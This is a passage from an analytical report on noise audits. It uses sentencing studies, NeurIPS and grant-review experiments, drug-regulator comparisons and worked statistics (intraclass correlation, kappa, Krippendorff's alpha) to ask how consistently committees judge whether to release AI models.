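The interviewers also asked each judge about the main purpose of the sentence in four of the cases. One case involved an older man with a long record who had played a minor part in a small fraud. Of the 78 judges asked about him, 34% wanted to deter him from further crime, 26% wanted to deter other people, and 26% wanted to keep him off the streets. The rest chose retribution or rehabilitation. In many of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest sentences and those who hoped for rehabilitation gave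 the shortest. This only weakly supports Kay's point that judges may differ because they have different aims, because the judges named their aims after choosing the sentences and the researchers counted some differences that chance alone would produce up to one time in five.

### Written cases and real ones

The sentences in this study were hypothetical, and the judges knew only seven facts about each defendant, far fewer than they would know in a real case. The study may therefore have measured how judges fill in a questionnaire rather than how they sentence real defendants. That doesn't show that real sentences vary less, because each difference between a written case and a real one could raise or lower the measured noise.

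Clancy and colleagues accept that more information might remove some of the disagreement. If two judges read only that a young man robbed a bank, one may imagine a frightened follower and the other a thug, and a fuller file would bring their sentences closer together. But Clancy and colleagues also point to earlier research in which officials who decided on sentences and parole relied on no more than about five factors, which suggests that seven facts may be enough. If each judge uses only five factors, a longer file could even increase the disagreement, because the judges would have more factors to choose from and might choose different ones.

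A study that gives every judge the same file also can't detect the inconsistency that comes from gathering the evidence, so it underestimates the total. Before a federal sentence, a probation officer spends three to four weeks interviewing the offender and others and writing a report for the judge. Another officer might ask different questions and write a different report.

The lack of stakes could also bias the measurement in either direction. People may answer carelessly when nothing depends on it, which adds random variation, and real judges may stay closer to the usual sentence because they expect criticism for departing from it. In both cases the study would overstate the noise. But participants may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching. A quiet interview also removes some of the things that affect judges at work, such as the weather; Sibony and Kahneman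 told McKinsey Quarterly that sentences vary with the temperature outside. These effects would make the measured noise too low.

To check whether judges had answered carelessly, Clancy and colleagues asked each one later in the interview how much individual facts, such as the use of a weapon, should affect a sentence. The answers closely matched the judge's earlier sentences, with correlations above 0.9 for some facts, so the judges were probably not answering at random. The researchers also compared their results with real sentences. A prior record, age, role in the crime and a guilty plea had the same order of importance for real bank robbers as for imaginary offenders, though age mattered less in real fraud cases. This comparison supports the results for the average judge, but it doesn't test whether judges differ as much in court as they did in the interviews.

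A 1974 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, provides better evidence on missing information. Judges in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, received presentence reports, based largely on 20 actual cases, instead of short cards. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, they still gave the same offenders dramatically different sentences. Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

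Evidence from decisions with real stakes has to come from court records. TRAC, a research group that analyses American government data, compared the median prison sentences of judges in the same courthouse. The medians differed by 16 months or more in half of the 159 courthouses, by over 60 months in five, and not at all in seven. But these judges sentenced different people, and some may have had more serious cases. TRAC warns in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that a difference between judges is not the same as unwarranted disparity. Medians can also hide disagreement, because two judges with the same median may still treat every type of offender differently.

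Judges differ substantially in both written cases and court records, and these two sources have different weaknesses. It is therefore safe to conclude that federal sentencing was noisy, but less safe to apply the four-year estimate to real courtrooms. Clancy and colleagues describe their figures as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of it. They still conclude that real disparity probably exceeds what they found, because they never gave a judge the same case twice and so missed the judges' disagreements with themselves. But other features of the study may have exaggerated the noise, so this omission alone doesn't show that real disparity was larger.

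### What the method assumes

A noise audit assumes that the reviewers are interchangeable. The organisation must want the same answer from each of them and be willing, in principle, to give any case to any of them. If an organisation sends difficult cases to its most experienced people, an audit of the whole staff measures disagreements that its customers may never encounter.

A noise audit also assumes that similar cases recur. The insurance company could learn about its future pricing from five policies because its underwriters would price many more like them. A leader can then estimate how much the noise costs each year and whether reducing it is worth the effort. For a singular decision, such as whether to release a particular AI model, it is much less clear what a sample of cases would represent.

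The common file has to contain everything a reviewer would use, so that reviewers don't need to ask questions or look for further evidence. Where finding the evidence is a large part of the job, an audit covers only the last step, because two reviewers who agree about a finished file might have put together very different files themselves.

Finally, participants have to answer independently. The auditors can ensure this during the audit, but many organisations make their real decisions in meetings, where people hear one another before committing to a view. Auditing the members individually then measures how much they disagree before the meeting. The group's decisions may vary less than the members' individual answers, or more if the outcome depends on who happens to speak first.

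## How is inconsistency turned into numbers?

A noise audit produces a table with a row for each reviewer and a column for each case. Auditors can calculate several measures of consistency from this table, and some make the same judgments look much more consistent than others do. In the invented audit below, four reviewers independently score the danger of three dossiers from 0 to 100.

| Reviewer | Dossier X | Dossier Y | Dossier Z | Reviewer's average |
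|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 35 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

### Splitting the spread

The scores for dossier X average 35. They are 15 points below that average, 5 below, 5 above and 15 above. Squaring these distances gives 225, 25, 25 and 225, and the average of the squares, the variance, is 125. The variance is 150 for dossier Y and 25 for dossier Z, so the average variance across the three dossiers is 100. Its square root, 10 points, is the system noise, which is roughly how far a reviewer's score typically is from the average score for the same dossier. Differences between the dossiers don't count towards system noise, because reviewers ought to score a dangerous model higher than a harmless one.

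Some researchers calculate system noise differently. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined people's answers to questions used for testing AI systems. It defines system noise as the standard deviation of all the numbers in the table, which here would be 15.8 points because it includes the differences between the dossiers. Noise figures from two studies may therefore not be comparable, so the formulas are worth checking first.

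Level noise comes from differences in the reviewers' averages. A's average is 10 points below the overall average of 50, D's is 10 above, and B's and C's equal it. The squared differences are 100, 100, 0 and 0, which average 50, so the level noise is √50, or about 7.1 points.

To find the pattern noise, we work out what each reviewer would have said if strictness were the only difference between them. D scores 10 points above average overall, so we would expect D to give 45, 60 and 75. D actually gave 50, 70 and 60, which leaves remainders of +5, +10 and −15. The remainders for A and for B are −5, 0 and +5, and for C they are +5, −10 and +5. The squares of all twelve remainders add up to 600 and average 50, so the pattern noise is also about 7.1 points. The squares of the two kinds of noise add up to the square of the whole:

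system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

100 = 50 + 50

In the federal sentencing study, the judges' overall severity corresponds to level noise and the interactions to pattern noise.

The two kinds of noise need different remedies. Suppose the organisation corrects for strictness by taking 10 points off all of D's scores and adding 10 to all of A's. D's scores for X and Y move closer to the average, but D's score for Z goes from 5 points below the average to 15 below. The correction removes the level noise but doesn't change the pattern noise. More than half of the pattern noise comes from D (350 of the 600), so it makes sense for the auditors to ask D what was different about Z. D may have noticed something the others missed.

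### Noise that a single round can't show

Because each reviewer scored each dossier only once, the remainders also contain any occasion noise. D's 70 for dossier Y, for example, may partly reflect a bad day.

If reviewers score some of the dossiers twice, the auditors can calculate the occasion noise. Each score consists of the reviewer's settled view plus a momentary deviation. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the settled view and leaves the difference between the two deviations. If the deviations are independent, the average squared difference is twice the square of the occasion noise. For example, if D scores dossier Y at 70 in March and 60 in May, the squared difference is 100, and half of that, 50, is an estimate of the square of the occasion noise. One pair gives a very rough estimate, so auditors need to average over many pairs.

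*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* reports a study with such repeats. Sixty-five examiners judged whether the same person had written different samples, and saw some sets twice, typically with about 70 other sets in between. Across 620 pairs of conclusions, they gave exactly the same answer 68% of the time and came within one category of it 92% of the time. Only 1% of pairs were direct opposites. When examiners changed their answer, they mostly changed how strongly they held a conclusion. Such a change could still matter in a release decision if the neighbouring categories were "release" and "release with restrictions".

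*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an editorial on radiation treatment, classes occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise, but some occasion noise can end up in level noise. If a reviewer scores every dossier during one gloomy afternoon, the mood may raise all the scores, which would look like strictness. To detect this, auditors have to schedule the repeat scoring for another day.

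### Intraclass correlation

A system noise of 10 points is a serious problem if the dossiers differ by 5 points and a minor one if they differ by 50. The intraclass correlation takes this into account by dividing the variance between dossiers by the total variance:

intraclass correlation = variance between dossiers / (variance between dossiers + unwanted variance)

It usually lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.60 means that 60% of the variation in single scores comes from differences between dossiers.

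The calculations so far describe only these four reviewers and three dossiers. An organisation usually wants to know about everyone it might have asked, and a small sample tends to understate the spread in the larger group. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) sets out the standard correction. We first add up the squared deviations for each source of variation. The dossier averages differ from the overall average by −15, 0 and 15, so their squares total 450, and multiplying by four reviewers gives 1,800. For the reviewer averages, the squares total 200, and multiplying by three dossiers gives 600. The squared remainders also total 600. We then divide each sum by the number of deviations that are free to vary, which is 2 for three dossiers, 3 for four reviewers and 2 × 3 = 6 for the remainders.

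| Source | Sum of squares | Divisor | Mean square | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dossiers | 1,800 | 2 | 900 | (900 − 100) / 4 = 200 |
| Reviewers' strictness | 600 | 3 | 200 | (200 − 100) / 3 = 33.3 |
| Remainder | 600 | 6 | 100 | 100 |

The subtractions in the last column correct for chance variation in the averages. Even if every reviewer were equally strict, their averages over three dossiers would differ a little because the remainders wouldn't cancel out exactly. This is why level noise makes up half of the squared noise in these twelve scores but only a quarter of the estimate for the wider pool. Both figures are correct, so auditors should state which one they are reporting.

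For a single reviewer, the intraclass correlation is 200 / (200 + 33.3 + 100) = 0.60. If the organisation averages four independent scores, the unwanted variance falls to a quarter, from 133.3 to 33.3, and the intraclass correlation rises to 200 / 233.3 = 0.86. Averaging leaves any bias unchanged.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result without the separate variances. If a single reviewer's intraclass correlation is *r*, the correlation for the average of *k* reviewers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, applied the formula to grant applications at four Norwegian research funders, using a dataset of 134,991 reviews. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders used about three to five reviewers per application on average, which raised the correlation for the average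 to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application. In the invented example, two reviewers would be enough.

The value of 0.60 measures absolute agreement, which requires reviewers to give the same score. If the organisation only wants to rank the dossiers, it can leave out the variance due to strictness, because a strict reviewer can still put them in the right order. This gives the consistency version, 200 / 300 = 0.67. A developer that compares scores with a fixed limit needs absolute agreement, since a reviewer who always scores 10 points higher will withhold models that others would release.

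### Low correlation despite close agreement

The intraclass correlation depends on how much the dossiers differ as well as on how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose we add 10 points to every score for dossier X and subtract 10 from every score for dossier Z. The reviewers disagree as much as before, and the system noise is still 10. But the dossier averages are now 45, 50 and 55, so the mean square for dossiers falls from 900 to 100 and the estimated variance between dossiers is zero. This reduces the intraclass correlation from 0.60 to 0.

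The Norwegian data show a milder version of this. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between a reviewer's score and the mean score for the application, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Foundation Dam had the least disagreement of the four funders, at 0.54 points, and the lowest intraclass correlation, at 0.18. Its applications received similar scores, so even small disagreements obscured the differences between them. At the Kavli Trust, average disagreement was 1.00 point, but the correlation was higher, at 0.26, because the applications' scores were much more spread out. The Kavli figures come from only 12 reviewers.

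If a developer's candidate models resemble one another, reviewers might agree to within a few points on every dossier and still have a low correlation. An auditor could also raise the correlation by adding an obviously harmless model to the set, without making the reviewers more consistent about the difficult models. It is therefore safer to report the noise in points alongside the correlation.

### From scores to verdicts

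Suppose the developer releases any model that scores below 45. On dossier X, A, B and C would release the model and D would withhold it. Three of the six pairs of reviewers disagree, so pairwise disagreement is 50%. On dossier Y, A and C would release the model and B and D would withhold it, so four of the six pairs disagree (67%). On dossier Z, all four reviewers would withhold the model, so no pairs disagree (0%).

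A cut-off can exaggerate small differences between reviewers and hide large ones. With a cut-off of 45, A and B reach opposite verdicts on dossier Y although their scores, 40 and 50, are only 10 points apart, while B and D are 20 points apart and agree. Dossier Z has the narrowest spread in the table, and its reviewers are unanimous. If the developer moved the cut-off to 65 and the reviewers' opinions of the models stayed the same, Z would have the most disagreement, with two reviewers for release and two against, and X would have none.

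If reviewers give a score before their verdict, auditors can use the scores to measure how much reviewers differ and the verdicts to see whether the difference affects the decision. With verdicts alone, auditors can't tell a narrow miss from a wide gap or predict what would happen if the developer changed its limit.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the dossiers. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

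kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their usual approval rate but assigned verdicts at random.

Cohen's kappa is suitable for two fixed reviewers who both judge every case, as Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains in a preprint about the evaluation of AI agents. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, provided that every case receives the same number of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It also works when some judgments are missing, and it can count some disagreements as larger than others. With four options, for example, it can treat "release in full" as closer to "release with restrictions" than to "withhold". Its formula compares two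 rates of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example with a cut-off of 45, 7 of the 18 pairs of verdicts on the same dossier disagree, or 39%. The table contains five verdicts for release and seven for withholding, so two drawn at random would differ 53% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.39 / 0.53, or about 0.27. We can also calculate alpha from the original scores. The squared difference averages 267 between two scores for the same dossier and 545 between any two scores in the table, so alpha is 1 − 267 / 545, or about 0.51. The reviewers look much less consistent when we compare their verdicts instead of their scores.

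Both measures can also give surprising results when reviewers approve nearly every model. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 models, and each approves 95.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 90 | 5 |
| First reviewer blocks | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 models. But chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. Alpha is also about −0.05. If each reviewer had approved half of the models and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

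The negative value is informative, because these reviewers never blocked the same model. If approvals are routine and the purpose of the review is to catch a few dangerous models, 90% agreement greatly overstates how consistent the reviewers are. However, the result depends on very few cases. If two of the five models each reviewer blocked had been the same, kappa would have risen to 0.37. Kappa also doesn't show whether reviewers approve most models out of habit or because most of the models are safe. Auditors should therefore publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

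### The trouble with "substantial"

Researchers often translate these measures into words. On one popular scale, a kappa above 0.21 is "fair", one above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban points out that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for evaluating AI. It has none for release decisions either. In the example with a cut-off of 45, Fleiss' kappa is 0.20 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.27, so the same twelve verdicts show "fair" agreement by alpha but not by kappa.

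Labels for the intraclass correlation also conflict. Values of 0.60 and 0.86 are "moderate" and "good" on the scale in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, but "good" and "excellent" on the scale in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether a value is good enough should depend on what the measurement is for.

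The practical concern in a release decision is how often a different panel would have reached a different verdict. If the developer drew many panels of four from the same pool to score dossier Y, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, on the estimates above. Suppose the average for the whole pool is 50 and the panels' averages follow a bell curve. Even with an "excellent" correlation of 0.86, about one panel in five would then average below 45 and release the model, while the others would withhold it.

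Caban proposes a stricter threshold than usual, an alpha of at least 0.80, for scoring used to decide whether to deploy a system. Caban's own data suggest that this will be hard to meet where reviewers have to interpret what they read. Caban and three language models independently classified 55 papers on AI evaluation. Alpha was 0.83 for which measure of agreement each paper used, but only 0.54 for whether that measure suited the study. Release decisions resemble the second, harder task, though human reviewers might agree more or less, since three of the four raters were AI systems.

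### How many reviewers and dossiers?

Generalizability theory is a way to plan such measurements. Researchers run a study in which they vary the reviewers, the cases and any other source of variance that matters to them, such as the occasion, and estimate how much variance comes from each source and each combination. They then use these estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. *Validity of a new assessment rubric for a short-answer test*, a study of physiotherapists and students, also separated the questions in the test, because some candidates did relatively better on some questions than on others. A study of release judgments could separate biological risks from cyber risks in the same way.

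With the variances estimated above, a developer could compare panels of different sizes.

| Reviewers per dossier | Intraclass correlation of their average | Standard deviation between panels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 4.1 |

Each doubling of the panel reduces the noise by the same proportion, so the first few extra reviewers help most. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the variance estimates, which are very uncertain when they come from four reviewers.

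Adding dossiers improves the estimate of each reviewer's strictness, but doesn't make the score for any one dossier more reliable. With three dossiers, the remainders alone make a reviewer's average vary by about 5.8 points, which is as large as the estimated differences in strictness between reviewers. With twelve dossiers, this chance variation would fall to 2.9 points.

The theory also shows whether it is better to ask more people or to ask the same people again. In *Validity evidence and reliability of a simulated patient feedback instrument*, judges rated recordings of the feedback that people playing patients gave after a practice consultation, and did so on more than one occasion. The published percentages add up to more than 100, but the reliability can be recalculated from the variances. It is about 0.62 with one judge on one occasion. A second occasion with the same judge would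 raise it to 0.68, while a second judge would raise it to 0.77. Judges in that study were fairly consistent with themselves, so asking them again would mostly have repeated the same personal opinion. A second reading would be more useful if release reviewers often contradicted themselves.

When the same panel judges two models' dossiers, each member's strictness affects both scores and cancels out in the comparison. If a different panel judges each model, a difference between the scores may mean only that one panel was stricter.

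### When the judges vary more than the papers

Few studies have separated these sources of variation on a large scale without a planned experiment. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) did so with 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, a service on which invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers. In these ratings, 12,649 judges rated 193,128 papers as "good", "very good" or "exceptional".

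The researchers used a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of all judges and papers together. In the simple version, each rating is the sum of an overall average, an amount for the paper, an amount for the judge's generosity, and a remainder. Judges accounted for 26% of the variance and papers for 18%. The papers' share is the intraclass correlation for a single judge, 0.18, which is as low as the least reliable Norwegian funder's. When the researchers added the journal to the model, it accounted for 5% of the variance and the papers' share fell to 10%, but the judges' share hardly changed.

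The full model also estimated pattern noise. Judges could tag papers with descriptions such as "new finding" or "technical advance". The researchers condensed these tags into six factors and let the weight of each factor vary by judge, since one judge might value technical advances more than another does. Differences in overall generosity now accounted for 11.5% of the variance and differences in the weights for 49.5%, so judges accounted for 61% in total. Papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

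A model with so many adjustable weights might fit patterns that arose by chance. To test this, Ward and colleagues shuffled the factor scores so that ratings no longer went with the right tags, then fitted the model again. The share of the variance explained by the weights fell from 49% to 0.6%. The connection between tags and ratings is therefore real, but its meaning is less clear, because the judge who rated a paper also chose its tags. One judge may tag any paper with a new method as a "technical advance", while another saves the tag for papers they consider exceptional. The model would give these judges different weights even if they rated every paper identically. Shuffling can't rule this out, because it breaks the link between tags and ratings whether that link comes from tagging habits or from differences in what judges value.

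In the full model, the shares for judges, papers and journals add up to 68%, but the overall measure of fit suggests that the model explains only 42% of the variance. The shares for the weights depend on the scale of the factor scores, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The simple model's finding that judges matter more than papers doesn't depend on the tags, so it is safer to rely on than the 61% figure.

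Even the simple model has very little data on each paper. Papers received only 1.24 ratings on average, so at least three-quarters had just one. If a paper's only rating is "exceptional", the model can use only the judge's other ratings to estimate whether the paper was outstanding or the judge generous. Judges also chose which papers to recommend. A judge who writes only about outstanding work will look generous, so the model may attribute differences in paper quality to the judge's generosity.

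Ward and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the full model with about 76,000 ratings, using only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers. The shares for papers, journals and weights stayed similar, but the share for generosity fell. They accept that their original figure for generosity may partly reflect judges with only one rating. The smaller dataset still has the problem that judges choose which papers to rate. The papers on H1 Connect were also similar in quality, since even the lowest rating is a recommendation. This similarity reduces the papers' share, just as it lowered the Foundation Dam's correlation.

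The Norwegian grant reviews, in which funders assigned applications to reviewers, suggest that strictness isn't always so important. When Hesselberg and colleagues removed each reviewer's general strictness or leniency from the scores, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. This isn't directly comparable with the 26% from H1 Connect, because the 1.5% is a share of the disagreement about the same application and the 26% is a share of all the variation in ratings. Neither result necessarily applies to reviewers of AI models. An audit of release judgments could avoid the main weaknesses of the H1 Connect data if every reviewer scored every dossier and someone else classified what the dossiers contained.

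## Do separate committees given the same file reach the same decision?

Developers usually get a recommendation from a committee before releasing a model, as OpenAI's leadership does from the Safety Advisory Group. The committee's members may disagree widely and still make a single recommendation. Their disagreement matters less to the public than whether another committee would have made the same recommendation from the same file. A committee should be more consistent than its individual members because their differences partly cancel out, but this depends on how independently they judge.

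### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose reviewers' scores for a dossier have a standard deviation of 10 points around the average score of everyone the developer might have asked. If four of them score it independently, their variances add, so the variance of the sum is 4 × 100 = 400. Dividing the sum by four to get the average divides the variance by 4², or 16, which leaves a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so halving the noise takes four times as many reviewers.

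The scores cancel less if a high score from one member makes a high score from another more likely. If any two members' deviations have a correlation of *ρ*, and σ is the standard deviation of a single score, then:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, four reviewers reduce the noise to √(100 × 0.475), or 6.9 points.

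| Correlation between members | 1 member | 4 members | 16 members | Limit for a very large committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even an enormous committee is noisier than four people who judge independently.

Deference to a leader produces this kind of correlation. Suppose the chair speaks first and the other three members each move halfway from their own score to the chair's. The chair's view then makes up 62.5% of the committee's average and each of the others 12.5%, so the noise is 6.6 points instead of 5. But the members end up closer together than they started, so to anyone watching the meeting the noise would appear to have fallen.

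A reassuring briefing that only some committees hear adds to the disagreement between them. But if every committee reads the same misleading test result, it biases them all in the same direction, and averaging their judgments doesn't remove that bias.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where committees accept or reject each paper. NeurIPS, one of the most prominent, has twice used real submissions to test how consistent its committees' decisions are. In 2014 the two programme chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 papers at random and sent each to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), the chairs' later account, reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%.

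*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each chosen paper and split the reviewers at random between two copies. Each copy normally had at least three reviewers, an area chair who led their discussion, and a senior area chair. None of them knew that a second copy existed. The two committees made opposite recommendations on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%.

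The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after reading the first reviews. The calculation counts these as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Without them, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%. That is 31% fewer splits than chance would produce, the same improvement as in 2014. Neither way of counting shows the increase in noise that many researchers had expected because submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014.

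In 2021, the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, and accepted only 15% of those that the first rejected, whichever committee is counted as the first. The rates differ because there were roughly 200 acceptances and many more rejections, so the split decisions were a larger share of the acceptances. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, with only 3 in common. If AI developers approve most models, a second committee would overturn decisions to withhold a model more often than decisions to release one.

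For 24 papers, every member of one committee agreed to accept and every member of the other agreed to reject. So even if all of an AI developer's reviewers agree, the developer can't conclude that another set of reviewers would agree with them.

One small part of the experiment is closer to a safety review. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, which sent it to specialists. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what deserves a flag. If an organisation examines a danger closely only after somebody raises it, much of its inconsistency may arise at this first step.

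The chairs also asked committee leaders why they had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the leader called the paper borderline. In 45% the leader stood by the committee's decision, and in 7% the leader preferred the other committee's. Some disagreements were over how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. More careful checking could reduce the second kind of disagreement without anyone changing their standards.

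The 2014 scores allow a rough check on how much the committees gained from averaging. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper, with variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With strictness removed, two single reviewers' scores should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 that they observed between the two committees' average scores. But averages of three independent reviewers should agree better than single reviewers do, with a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, given the same variances.

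The observed 0.55 has a standard error of 0.065, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. Members of a committee may have influenced one another, or their area chair may have picked reviewers with similar tastes. The model's split between shared and personal opinion may also be wrong. If the 2021 committees were similar, discussion can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between their average scores was already only 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews, and it was 0.586 at the end of the process.

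These experiments resemble a release decision in that specialists judged real files under a chair's guidance and their decisions had consequences. But papers compete for a limited number of places, whereas a developer is supposed to compare a model with a limit on risk. Reviewers also had to judge how interesting a paper was, which is partly a matter of taste. An AI developer's committee can ask for more tests before it decides, which may settle some borderline cases or give the members more to disagree about.

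### Grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends grant applications to panels of scientists. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers judge applications from the same group of 25 under a close copy of the NIH procedure (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). The researchers found no agreement about quality in either the ratings or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score, though one investigator told the University of Wisconsin that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves (Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

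The 2018 finding of "no agreement" is better evidence about close cases than about all cases. It doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad, because all 25 applications had won funding, some only after revision, and so were much alike in quality. Similar cases lower the intraclass correlation, as the Norwegian grant data showed. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed scores for the full range of applications at NIH and another organisation and estimated reliability above 0.6 at both. When they kept only the best applications, estimates of zero became quite likely. A release committee may also face mostly close cases, if nobody sends it the obviously harmless models.

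An earlier paper from the same group, *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), compared whole panels. The researchers set up and filmed four panels with 42 experienced reviewers in total. Three reviewers on each panel read each application beforehand and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave each of those a final score.

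Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 afterwards within panels, and fell from 0.23 to −0.05, slightly worse than chance, between them. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panels' scores, using only assigned reviewers, grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. With so few applications, a change that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

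The films show how two panels can score the same application differently. On one panel, the three assigned reviewers each announced a final score of 4 for an application. The chair said that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score for such an application, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. A second panel gave the application a final 3, although its assigned reviewers had started from the same average as the first panel's, 3.0. Each panel seems to have decided for itself what the numbers meant, since NIH describes them only with words such as "exceptional" and "outstanding". A developer's committee similarly has to interpret "significantly help".

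Other comparisons are less discouraging, though they don't show that meetings make separate panels agree with each other. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two randomly formed panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European grant programme, found high agreement among experts both before and after they met. But it compared experts, who usually worked in groups of three, with their own group's consensus, not with other groups given the same proposal.

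Grant panels and release committees both predict what will come of something new, and in both a confident specialist can sway the other members. But approving a dangerous model may cause deaths, whereas a grant panel that turns down a good application wastes an opportunity. The risk of deaths could make release committee members either more careful or more divided.

### Drug regulators

Drug approval looks more like model release. A company submits evidence about its own product, and an agency decides whether the benefits justify risks to the public. Many drugs go through this twice, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 new medicines in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020). The agencies agreed on whether to approve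 in 91% to 98% of cases. When they differed, it was most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the company had given them different clinical data.

This is far more agreement than the NeurIPS committees or the grant panels reached, but the comparison is biased in the regulators' favor. Both agencies approve most of the applications they decide on, so they would often agree even by chance. They also exchange views on science and standards, so they aren't fully independent. However, their files sometimes differ, so some of their disagreements aren't inconsistency in the sense used here.

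Regulators also have long-established standards and direct evidence, which release committees lack. Before approval, a drug has usually gone through trials that measure its effects on patients, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model helps terrorists. If these advantages explain why regulators agree, release committees can't expect to match that agreement just by copying their review process.

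### Coherent members, incoherent committee

A committee with more consistent members is not always more consistent itself. Miller and Rachmilevitch (2024) prove this in *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* for one sense of "consistent", in which a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Judges can be consistent in this sense and still disagree with one another.

Their earlier working paper, *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem* (2012), has an example with three people and three options that can be recast as a release decision. Alice ranks restricted release first, full release second, and delay third. Bob ranks delay first, restricted release second, and full release third. Carol prefers restricted release to delay, delay to full release, and full release to restricted release, so her preferences are circular. If the committee votes on two options at a time, restricted release beats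 both of the others and delay beats full release, so the committee has a clear ranking even though Carol doesn't.

Carol then notices her mistake and ranks full release first, delay second and restricted release last. Now restricted release beats full release, full release beats delay, and delay beats restricted release, each by two votes to one. Correcting Carol's circular preferences has made the committee's preferences circular, so its decision depends on the order of voting. If the chair first puts full release against delay, full release wins and then loses to restricted release. If the chair starts with restricted release against delay, delay wins and then loses to full release.

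Miller and Rachmilevitch show that making members more coherent will sometimes make the group less coherent under any voting rule that follows unanimous preferences, compares two options without regard to views about a third, and lets no single member dictate the result. The theorem doesn't show that this is common. It can't happen under majority voting if every member has a favourite point on a scale from full release to delay and likes options less the further they are from it. Carol's corrected ranking doesn't fit this pattern, because she likes the middle option least.

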